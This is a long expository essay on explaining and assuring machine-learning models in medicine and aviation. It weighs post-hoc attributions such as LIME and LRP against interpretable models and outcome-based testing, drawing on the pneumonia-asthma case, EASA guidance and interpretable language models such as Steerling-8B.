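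McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the convolutional network is the fairer of the two, because making a model blind to a protected trait rarely removes the risk of bias and can even increase it. Body weight is among the inputs, for example, and men are heavier on average, so a network that ignores recorded gender can still treat men and women differently. Ignoring gender can also do harm, since a breath of 500 millilitres may be normal for a tall man but too deep for a short woman, and a network that can't take sex into account may assess it wrongly. The other network's use of age isn't necessarily a fault either, since age may affect recovery.

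To find out whether either network is unfair, a regulator would have to compare its errors for men and women, and the paper doesn't report that comparison. The paper claims only that the attributions help regulators ask the right questions about particular groups of patients.

Another problem with using DeepLIFT to compare these networks is that its attributions can depend on a network's layers as well as on its decisions, as Sundararajan and colleagues object. These two networks have different designs, so part of the contrast could come from the layers alone. Even so, the contrast gives a regulator a reason to check, which the accuracy figures alone would not have done. The regulator could switch the recorded gender of every test patient, run both networks again and count the decisions that change.

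### A planted shortcut and an accidental one

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether explanations change people's minds about a bad model. They trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. As they intended, the model learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

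The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it worked. They answered again after seeing LIME explanations, which highlighted the snow.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible factor | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This large change is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the students distrusted the model from the start, and nearly half had already thought of snow. The same students answered both times, and no control group looked at the pictures again without seeing explanations. Jacovi and Miller's test of warranted trust requires trust to vary with the model's quality. The experiment used only a bad model, so it can't show whether explanations help people recognise faults or just make them more suspicious.

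*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a fault that nobody planted. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two image classifiers that both did very well on a standard collection of photographs. Using layer-wise relevance propagation, they found that one classifier recognised many horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and other researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the tags.

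The classifier at fault used Fisher vectors, not a deep network. This older technique summarises small patches of an image as a long list of statistics, then applies a comparatively simple classifier to the list. The deep network in the same study, which other researchers had already trained on a much larger set of images, based its decision on the horse and rider. People who cite the horse classifier as an example of what deep networks do are therefore mistaken, but it is still good evidence that an explanation can reveal a shortcut that accuracy figures do not show.

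This is good evidence because Lapuschkin and colleagues went on to change the pictures. When they cut out the tag, the Fisher vector model's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the deep network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a sports car, the Fisher vector model's classification changed from car to horse. The attribution had suggested that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag, and these experiments confirmed it without depending on the attribution being correct.

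An explanation that shows no shortcut is harder to interpret, because its value as evidence depends on how often explanations expose the shortcuts that exist. Suppose that 20 out of 100 candidate models rely on a shortcut, and that explanations expose half of these and raise no false alarms. Of the 90 models whose explanations show no shortcut, 10 will still rely on one, so such an explanation lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to about 11%. If explanations exposed nine shortcuts out of ten, the chance would fall to about 2%. The husky and horse cases are each a single success, so they can't establish the detection rate. Measuring it requires controlled tests on many models with known faults.

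### Rudin's objection

Rudin set out the best-known objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), where she urges developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation that matched everything the network computes would be the same as the network, so nobody would need the network as well. An explanation simple enough to be useful must therefore be wrong about the network somewhere. She adds that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people can't trust them, and so they can't trust the network either.

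This is hard to answer when the explanation is a substitute model, such as the linear formula that LIME fits. But an explanation can also be a true statement about one aspect of the network. "The alarm would not have sounded if this patient's heart rate had been normal" can be exactly right without reproducing the whole computation. Such a statement may still leave out something important, as the Shapley values did when they were identical for two hospital models that treated other patients differently. A regulator can sometimes deal with omissions by asking more questions, but may not notice an error in the substitute model.

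Two replies accept that explanations are approximations but argue that they are still useful. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues that scientists have always learned from models they know to be partly false. Even an interpretable model only approximates the world, so anyone who finds it useful should be able to accept an explanation that approximates a network. Oh calls the standard "bounded factivity", meaning truth within limits that the user has explicitly acknowledged.

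Oh's main example is a study by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreatic tissue. Medical accounts of the disease centre on beta cells, which produce insulin. The best network instead relied on two other types of cell and on nerve structures. The explanations also drew the researchers' attention to fat cells, so they measured the distance from fat cells to the clusters of hormone-producing cells. This distance was significantly shorter in patients with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass.

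The example shows that an explanation can lead to a discovery, but Klein and colleagues confirmed the discovery by measuring tissue, so it would stand even if the explanation had misdescribed the network. The same error would mislead a regulator who wants to know whether the network is safe, because the regulator is studying the network itself. In addition, Oh assumes that the model approximates the natural phenomenon well, which is much of what someone judging whether to trust the model has to find out.

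Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, write about doctors who use a system, not scientists. They point out that human experts often can't accurately report how they reached a judgment, but people still rely on their explanations. In their view, an imperfect explanation can still help a doctor predict how a system will respond to a change in its inputs and decide when to overrule it. They cite experiments in support, but say more research is needed on when explanations help.

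They also concede that post-hoc explanations may not reliably detect spurious correlations. This matters because detecting them was the original argument for explanations over accuracy figures. The comparison with human experts does not make up for this weakness. Patients rely on a surgeon's explanation partly because the surgeon has a licence, a record of results and colleagues who would object to a bad decision. If those are the reasons patients rely on it, the comparison supports checking a system's record at least as much as explaining its decisions.

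Hatherley and colleagues themselves describe a case in which a false explanation fails. A manager turns down a proposal and blames the budget, but actually fears losing influence. Lack of money might be a good reason to refuse, but the manager will still refuse if someone finds the money.

### Approximations with and without a known error

The analogy with science is strongest where scientists know how large their models' errors are. The textbook formula for the period of a pendulum assumes small swings. If the pendulum swings 20 degrees to each side, the true period is about 0.8% longer than the formula gives, and at 90 degrees it is about 18% longer. Clockmakers can use the formula safely because they know the size of the error in advance.

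The linear formula that LIME fitted to Model A, the hospital model in which a fast heart rate and low blood pressure interact, can be used in the same way. With equal weights on all four cases, its estimates are always within 0.1 of the model's. The alarm sounds at a risk of 0.35, so a doctor who knows both numbers can tell from any estimate below 0.25 or above 0.45 whether it will sound, but has to run the model for anything in between.

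| Patient's signs | Linear estimate | Model A's risk | What the doctor can conclude from the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.1 | No alarm |
| Fast heart rate only | 0.3 | 0.2 | Uncertain, run the model |
| Low blood pressure only | 0.4 | 0.3 | Uncertain, run the model |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.8 | Alarm |

Knowing the approximation's error lets a doctor tell where to trust it. A doctor who doesn't know the error would trust all four estimates, including the one that wrongly predicts an alarm.

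The replies to Rudin therefore hold only if somebody has measured the explanation's error for the kind of case at hand. Oh requires users to know where an explanation departs from the truth, but admits that bounded factivity has no measurable criteria yet and leaves open how much accuracy is enough. Without a measurement, an explanation can still suggest what to investigate, as the copyright tag did, but it isn't evidence that a network is sound.

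Aircraft engineers sometimes replace a slow physics simulation with a machine-learned model that approximates it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants who do this to document the accuracy of the original simulation, so that they can verify the model against it, and to identify and mitigate the extra uncertainty that the model introduces. EASA did not write this guidance for explanations, but a LIME formula approximates a network in much the same way, so it would be reasonable to require the same of anyone who offers one as evidence.

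### Explanations in a safety case

Safety engineers can use this kind of evidence in a safety case, or assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. For the ventilator network, the overall claim might be that a hospital can safely use it to advise doctors on weaning adult patients. This would depend on narrower claims, for instance that the training records resemble those of the hospital's own patients, that the network is accurate for these patients, and that it does not depend on features that would cause errors there. The attribution is mainly relevant to the last claim, and the developer would also have to show that it is accurate enough to support that claim.

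McDermid and colleagues expect explanations to be useful before and after release. Before release, they can help a developer justify the choice of model and data to a regulator. After release, explanations of critical predictions can provide evidence for a "dynamic" assurance case, which engineers revise as evidence comes in. For example, if explanations showed that the alertness score suddenly stopped affecting predictions after nurses began to record it differently, the engineers would have reason to reconsider the earlier approval.

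The York team also doubts that machine learning will ever be verified as rigorously as conventional software, and suggests that the argument may come to rely more on explanations. EASA is more cautious. Its guidance treats learning assurance, meaning the controls on data, training and testing, as a prerequisite, and describes explainability as impractical without it. On this view, developers can use explanations to supplement evidence from tests but not to replace it.

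### What the European aviation regulator asks for

EASA set out its expectations in a March 2024 concept paper, Issue 02 of its guidance on machine learning. The paper is not legally binding, but it indicates what the agency is likely to ask of manufacturers seeking approval. It separates the explanations that engineers and investigators need from those that pilots and other users need.

| | Development and post-operation explainability | Operational explainability |
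|---|---|---|
| Audience | Engineers, certification authorities, safety investigators | Flight crew, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers |
| Purpose | To understand the model, find remaining bias and unintended behaviour, and analyse events afterwards | To understand how the system reached a result while using it |
| Systems covered | All levels of automation | Systems that support a person's decisions, and more automated ones |
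| Main requirements | Documented explanation methods, confidence estimates, monitoring, recorded data | Explanations that are understandable, relevant, timely, valid and at the right level of detail |

The paper lists nine objectives for development and post-operation use. The applicant must first identify who needs explanations and what for, then choose and document suitable methods. EASA cites saliency maps, which mark the influential parts of an image, and local approximations only as examples, because it expects the techniques to change.

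The other six objectives do not involve attribution. The system must indicate a confidence level for each output. It must monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for, and whether its outputs and confidence levels stay within their specified limits. The applicant must also provide a way to record the monitoring results and the operational data needed to explain the system's behaviour later.

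EASA requires recording to start automatically, no later than the system itself, and to continue for as long as the system operates. The data is meant for the operator's safety monitoring, the manufacturer's continuing assessment of the system, and official accident investigations. Investigators must be able to use the record to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and identify when cooperation between the system and its user broke down, which may require recording voices or images of the workstation. On an aircraft, the data must be stored in a memory unit that can survive a crash and keep its contents for a long time without power. If the manufacturer has also kept the exact version of the network, investigators can recompute a decision from the recorded inputs and apply any explanation method they choose.

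EASA expects that as systems take over more decisions, their users will lose track of the logic behind those decisions, and it wants operational explanations to make up for this. It notes that an explanation can be good without raising trust, as when it warns of a malfunction. EASA considers the existing rules on cockpit design sufficient for systems that only present information to a pilot in an improved form.

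In November 2025 EASA began to turn this guidance into regulation with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In Halldale's aviation training article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA states that organisations would have to keep traceable records to support oversight and investigations. The proposal would also bar systems in certified environments from learning while in operation. This would make decisions easier to explain later, because investigators could examine the same network that made them. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further in the same article and calls systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their processing.

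The public consultation was due to close in February 2026, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. That article and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) both reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to connect the general framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations that may have no human user present.

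The notice had not become a rule by September, when EASA (2026) still described it as a proposal in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The paper did not list the second proposal among EASA's recent publications.

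## The case for models whose reasoning can be read directly

Rudin argues that an interpretable model's explanation cannot depart from its computation, because the two are the same. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether police will arrest someone again after release. It takes more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. An algorithm called CORELS, working from data for Broward County in Florida, found three rules that predict about as well:

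- Predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20.
- Predict an arrest for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences.
- Predict an arrest for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest. A judge can see immediately that these rules ignore how serious the current charge is, and can allow for that. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Short rules also make clerical errors less likely. If clerks get 1% of answers wrong, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers will contain an error, compared with 3% of those with three answers.

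But COMPAS isn't a deep network. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. In her comparison, a secret formula with 130 factors had no advantage over three rules, but that doesn't show that readable models can match deep networks.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset, their AUC, the chance of ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors.

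Another method produced rules that people could read, and one of these rules gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than those without it. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that had lowered their risk.

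The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received more aggressive treatment, so a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project chose a logistic regression model instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could fix it by changing one weight.

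The researchers inferred the asthma pattern in the neural network from other models of the same patients, and nobody found it in the network itself. The inference is reasonable because the pattern is a kind of shortcut. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that models score better on the test data if they learn it. He considers the uncorrected model good for a health insurer but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

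### An additive model of the same problem

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 factors. They used a generalized additive model with pairwise terms, or GA²M:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the patient's risk of death, and the left side is its log-odds. β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one factor, and each fᵢⱼ covers the interaction of two factors. The training algorithm first fits the best model without pairs. It then ranks all pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain, and keeps as many as help it predict held-out data. In this case it kept 10 of 1,035 pairs, for a total of 56 terms.

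A person can read the whole of this model, which contains no deep network. Each single term is a graph, each pair is a heat map, and the prediction is their sum. For example, the heat map for age and cancer shows that among patients with cancer, the youngest have the highest risk, while among those without cancer, risk rises with age. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes some newer versions that use a small neural network to compute each curve. Because each network has only one or two inputs, a graph still shows everything it does.

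In this model, asthma again lowered the predicted risk. A doctor could correct this by deleting or changing the asthma term. Suppose a patient's other terms and β₀ add up to −2.0, which gives a risk of 11.9%, and asthma contributes −0.3, which brings the total to −2.3 and the risk to 9.1%. Deleting the asthma term returns the risk to 11.9%, and changing it to +0.3 raises the risk to 15.4%. Caruana and colleagues centre every term on an average of zero, so deleting one doesn't push predictions up or down overall.

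The doctor has to choose the new value from medical knowledge, because the records contain few asthmatic patients who received ordinary care. Removing asthma from the data and retraining would be less reliable, because the model could attribute part of asthma's effect to a correlated factor such as wheezing.

The curves also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, the researchers believe that the 1990s network had learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed these patterns at the time because the readable rules didn't include them. The heart-rate curve revealed that staff had entered zero for 91% of patients, apparently because their heart rate was normal or nobody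 had measured it, and that there were no recorded values between 40 and 120.

Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves as causal. For instance, predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. The jumps might reflect retirement or a change in how doctors treat very old patients, or they might be an accident of the data.

Models also become harder to read as they grow. The same team built a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Nobody can realistically study that many graphs, so for each of three patients the team showed the six terms that added most to the patient's risk. Unlike LIME's coefficients, these terms are the exact quantities the model adds up, but a fault in a term nobody looks at would still go unnoticed.

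### Prototypes and concepts

Additive models need factors that already mean something to people, such as age. A single pixel means very little, so designers of interpretable image networks usually keep a deep network to process the picture and make only the last steps readable.

Rudin describes a *prototype network* for recognising birds. During training, it picks out parts of the training pictures as prototypes, such as the head of one sparrow or the throat of another. For a new picture it does the following:

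1. A deep network converts each part of the picture into a list of numbers.
2. A prototype layer measures how similar each part is to every stored prototype.
3. The final layer multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up for each species.

A person can inspect the prototypes, the similarity scores and the weights, which actually determine the decision. But the first step is an ordinary deep network, and it determines which parts count as similar. Two patches that look unrelated to a person can therefore match closely, and two that look alike can match because of something else, such as the lighting. A birdwatcher who reads "this head looks like that head" knows that the match contributed to the decision, but not which features produced the match.

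*Concept bottleneck networks* replace the prototypes with concepts that people have named in advance:

x → c = φ(x) → y = ψ(c)

A deep network scores the input on a set of concepts, and a simple function, often a weighted sum, turns the scores into a decision. For a chest X-ray, the concepts might include fluid around the lung and a collapsed lung. Training requires correct labels for the concepts as well as for the diagnosis. A radiologist can read the scores and weights, and can change a wrong score to see how that affects the decision, but can't see how the deep network arrived at the scores.

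A concept can also carry hidden information, a problem known as concept leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Suppose a network scores sports texts about men at 0.85 and those about women at 0.95. A reader sees "sports" in both cases, but the final layer can use the difference between the scores. The explanation correctly shows how the score affects the decision, but it is still misleading because the label describes only part of what the score contains.

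Leakage happens because training for accurate final decisions pushes φ to encode any useful information in the scores. Training φ separately from ψ removes this pressure, but the decision can then depend only on the listed concepts, and Gao and colleagues report that such strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy. *Hybrid* bottlenecks add a side channel for other information, which recovers some of the accuracy but lets part of the decision bypass the concepts.

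### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. The evidence for this is strongest for tables of meaningful factors, such as medical records. Caruana and colleagues report these AUC values:

| Method | Can a person read it? | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
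| Additive model without pairs | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes, if it is small | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs did best on the first task and nearly matched the best on the second. The table doesn't include a neural network, but on this pneumonia dataset the 1990s networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put them at roughly 0.86, level with the additive model.

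Rudin also cites a 2018 competition to predict loan defaults, organised by the credit-scoring company FICO, in which interpretable models did as well as black boxes with explanations. In her own work on failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team improved performance much more by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data, an advantage that a comparison on a fixed dataset leaves out.

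She also gives a general reason to expect that accurate interpretable models exist. When data are limited, many different models often perform almost equally well, and a large enough set of them will probably include a simple one. This is plausible for tabular data, where very different algorithms often get similar results, but a particular task may not have such a model. Equally accurate models can also rely on different factors, as the two ventilator networks appeared to, so a readable model doesn't necessarily show what a black box relies on. The additive pneumonia model exposed dangerous patterns in the data, but this didn't prove that any particular neural network used them.

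The case is weaker for images. Rudin says prototype networks have been about as accurate as the networks they came from, but she gives no figures and acknowledges that they are harder to train. Gao and colleagues also describe Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which combine curves that a person can plot. These networks often did worse than standard ones as the models or the number of inputs grew.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Accuracy would then be measured for each use instead of disputed in general, and a regulator could decide whether a small gain justifies a model that nobody can read.

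### Language models built to be interpretable

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that Rudin's choice between a black box and an interpretable model no longer exists in many fields, because nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023), in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, suggest making neural networks themselves interpretable instead of returning to traditional models.

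The largest attempt described here is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. The company first used a separate AI system to label its training text with more than 33,000 concepts, from broad topics to styles such as sarcasm. It then placed a concept bottleneck just before the model's output. For each possible next word, the score is an exact sum:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

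Steerling-8B uses named concepts, which have human-readable labels, and far more unnamed ones, which are learned during training. A user can see how much each named concept added to a word's score, and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. Steerling-8B is also trained to fill in masked words. These appear often in its training inputs, so a masked word is a natural baseline for integrated gradients.

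The network that computes the concept scores is still an ordinary deep network, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model. By their measure, concepts accounted for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to word scores. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a decision a person can read. They had an AI judge rate how well the words each concept favours match its name, and the average was 3.77 out of 5.

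The model's concept scores are part of the sum that produces each word. *Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the release, therefore goes too far in objecting that training the scores to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. But the labels may not describe all the information in the scores, which is the leakage problem again. Guide Labs tries to limit leakage by sometimes replacing the model's own scores with the correct concept labels during training, but it does this less often over time, so training still rewards leakage to some extent.

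Guide Labs' claims about performance have become more modest. In December, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) announced in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that they had reached this size "without sacrificing performance". The February release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026), placed the model "within range" of models trained on 2 to 7 times more data. In August, Madsen and colleagues put it within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times more computing power. All of these are the developer's own results.

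Some of the 10% gap between Steerling-8B and its rivals could come from its use of less computing power or its different way of generating text, rather than from its readability. A better test would compare it with an otherwise identical model without a concept bottleneck. Madsen and colleagues made this kind of comparison with smaller models and conclude that the bottleneck doesn't harm performance more as models grow. The bottleneck's share of the parameters falls from about 89% in a model with 10 million parameters to 4% in Steerling-8B. However, Steerling-8B's prediction error on unseen text was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 they had predicted from the smaller models, which leaves some doubt about whether the trend holds for much larger models.

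Leonelli proposes leaving the language model opaque but having a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, make the decision. To assess a claim for benefits, the language model would extract facts from the applicant's documents and pass them to the network. Experts would specify the diagram in advance, so an applicant could challenge a particular step in it. The language model would still have to determine, for example, whether a letter about irregular shifts means that the applicant is employed, and Leonelli calls this translation from text to variables the most uncertain part of the design.

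## The case for relying on tests and outcomes

Post-hoc explanations and interpretable models both depend on somebody understanding how a decision was made. London denies that medicine needs this understanding. Doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and researchers are still unsure why it works. London would judge a diagnostic network the same way, by whether it gets better results than the alternatives.

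### Treatments that worked and theories that failed

London's strongest examples are treatments whose explanations turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people developed cancer and died more often than the control group. Roughly nine out of ten drugs that enter development never win approval.

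London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, a tested result is better evidence than a plausible theory. He doesn't extend this to fields such as bridge building, where engineers can calculate how a structure will behave. But in medicine, he argues, choosing a less accurate model for the sake of simplicity can lead to deaths, because the simpler model misses disease that the more accurate one would have found.

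London also disputes the usual lesson of the pneumonia research, in which models gave asthmatic patients a lower risk of death. Those models correctly predicted who would die under the care hospitals already provided. A hospital could have used them to find patients who needed more than the usual care, but nobody had validated them for deciding whom to send home. London would therefore have regulators approve a network only for stated uses, much as they approve a drug for stated conditions.

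London is right about what the models predicted, but an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem to the hospital, because the patients in the test records had received the same care. A trial that sent patients home based on a model's predictions would have revealed it by harming some of them. The researchers found the problem without such a trial because they could read one of the rules.

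Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue more generally that developers can use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before a trial, which saves time and money. London sees the high failure rate of drug trials as a reason to distrust theories, while Cinà and colleagues see it as a reason not to start trials of many tools whose workings nobody knows. These views are compatible if developers use explanations to choose what to test and trials to find out whether it works. Cinà and colleagues say that thorough evaluation should be the default and that explanations can't replace it.

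Critics also doubt the comparison with drugs. Hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because the operator must know how the machine can fail. A lithium tablet is also the same in every hospital, while a network's inputs depend on local scanners, forms and habits. A network's good results in one hospital are therefore weaker evidence about the next than a drug's would be.

### Reliability as a reason for belief

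Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend computational reliabilism, a philosophical version of London's view. Their example is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If it gives trustworthy results most of the time, medical staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

Those who favor relying on tests argue that an explanation must itself be trusted. A heat map of a skin image comes from a second program, which the doctor understands no better than she understands the network. To trust the heat map, she needs evidence that the second program is reliable. If such evidence is enough to trust that program, it should also be enough to trust the network. This argument works against post-hoc explanations but not against a short list of rules, which needs no second program to explain it.

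For evidence of reliability, Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators from earlier work on computer simulations:

- *Verification and validation* compare the system's outputs with known solutions and with experimental data.
- *Robustness analysis* checks whether a result depends on the model's core features or is an artefact of its simplifications.
- A *track record* covers both successful and failed uses of such systems.
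- *Expert knowledge* is the judgement of specialists in the field.

They introduce their theory as one that does not require transparency, but then suggest transparency as a further indicator and even call it necessary. They leave the connection between the two for future work, so their position is less opposed to explanations than it first appears.

A system that is right "most of the time" can also be wrong much more often for some groups of patients. Suppose the dosing system is right for 60% of patients with kidney failure, who make up 2% of all patients, and for 99.8% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 99%, but a doctor treating a patient with kidney failure should use the 60% figure. Testers will find that figure only if they think to separate patients by kidney function.

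Even a justified belief doesn't determine what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms to spare the baby the side effects. Both put safety first, and no accuracy test can show which doctor is right.

### Evidence before and after release

The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi wants doctors to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because of the population it was trained on. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* summarises a 2020 talk in which she proposed aggressive audits for bias and said that explanations should be used to audit and monitor models. Cinà and colleagues report that Ghassemi and others later concluded that explanations can be useful in general but not for an individual case, because users often can't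 tell whether an explanation of a single case is sensible.

Ghassemi also co-wrote a broader proposal with 48 others. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing explanations for users with verification by experts. Patients take acetaminophen, a painkiller whose mechanism is not fully understood, because they trust the doctors and pharmacists who recommend it. People would likewise rely on AI outputs that qualified experts had verified. Developers could still study a model's internals but would not present the results to users as reasons for a decision.

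These proposals use two kinds of test that go beyond testing the system on a held-out part of the original data. *External validation* tests it on data from institutions that did not supply the training data. A *prospective trial* follows new patients, preferably comparing those treated with the system's help to those treated without it.

| Proposal | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
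| London | Validation for a stated use on several datasets, then a prospective trial against current care | Regular audits, with accuracy reassessed as clinical conditions change |
| Durán and Jongsma | Validation, robustness analysis and expert judgement | A growing track record, with doctors deliberating over what to do about results |
| Ghassemi | Audits for bias, and warnings about where the model is likely to fail | Monitoring, and updates when conditions change |
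| Afroogh and colleagues | Standard test protocols, expert review panels and certification | Audit trails, and experts who can challenge outputs |

Expert verification works best when experts can check the answer, as when a pathologist compares a network's reading of a scan with a biopsy. Nobody can check today whether a patient will deteriorate tomorrow, so certification of a system that makes such forecasts has to depend on how its past forecasts turned out.

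Monitoring protects patients only if somebody can withdraw the system, and the evidence for withdrawing it may take a long time to collect. If a network makes a fatal error once in 10,000 cases, a hospital with 50 cases a day will wait 200 days on average for the first one. A hundred such hospitals that pool their reports will see one every two days on average. Staff also have to recognise the error. When a network raises a false alarm and doctors treat a healthy patient, the patient's good health afterwards can make the treatment look successful.

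### What 3,000 cases without a failure can show

Suppose a network handles 3,000 test cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If a network's failure rate is 0.1%, the chance that it gets through 3,000 test cases without a failure is about 5%. Any higher rate would make that result even less likely, so testers who see no failures in 3,000 cases can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. For n cases without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n.

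A limit of 0.1% may be acceptable for minor errors. But if the network handles a million cases a year, the test is consistent with up to 1,000 failures a year. To show that severe failures happen at most once in a million cases, testers would need about three million cases without a severe failure.

Small groups of patients present the same difficulty. If only 30 of the 3,000 test patients have kidney failure, the limit for them is about 9.5%. The effective number of cases also shrinks if the cases are not independent. If the network tends to fail on all of one patient's scans or none, 3,000 scans from 300 patients may provide little more information than 300 independent cases, and the limit is then about 1%.

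Road safety is a well-known example, because fatal accidents are rare per mile. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, concluded that self-driving cars would have to drive millions or billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article about the research, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

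Even these figures assume that nothing changes. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, describes this as the best possible case and says the calculation is useful mainly for exposing overconfident claims. The post favors asking how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already have from their precautions.

Combining test results with earlier evidence about a network can make the tests much more informative. Suppose engineers have good reason to be 90% sure that a network is free of a certain fault, which would cause failures in 0.1% of cases if it were present. After 3,000 cases without a failure, the chance that the fault is present falls from 10% to about 0.5%. But the initial 90% has to come from something other than the test, such as strict controls on the design or an explanation whose accuracy somebody has checked.

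### Shortcuts that pass every test

Shortcuts limit what even a large test can show. Afroogh and colleagues mention models for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that detected patterns in the hospital's workflow instead of the disease. Such a model might rely on doctors' orders for a blood test that they request when they already suspect sepsis. Test records from the same hospital would also contain these orders, so the model would score well on any number of them.

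Supporters of testing reply that external data and stress tests can expose this. The model would become less accurate at a hospital that orders the blood test for everyone, just as Ribeiro and colleagues' religion classifier did on web pages. In a stress test, the developer changes one condition, for example by deleting the test orders from the records, and runs the model again.

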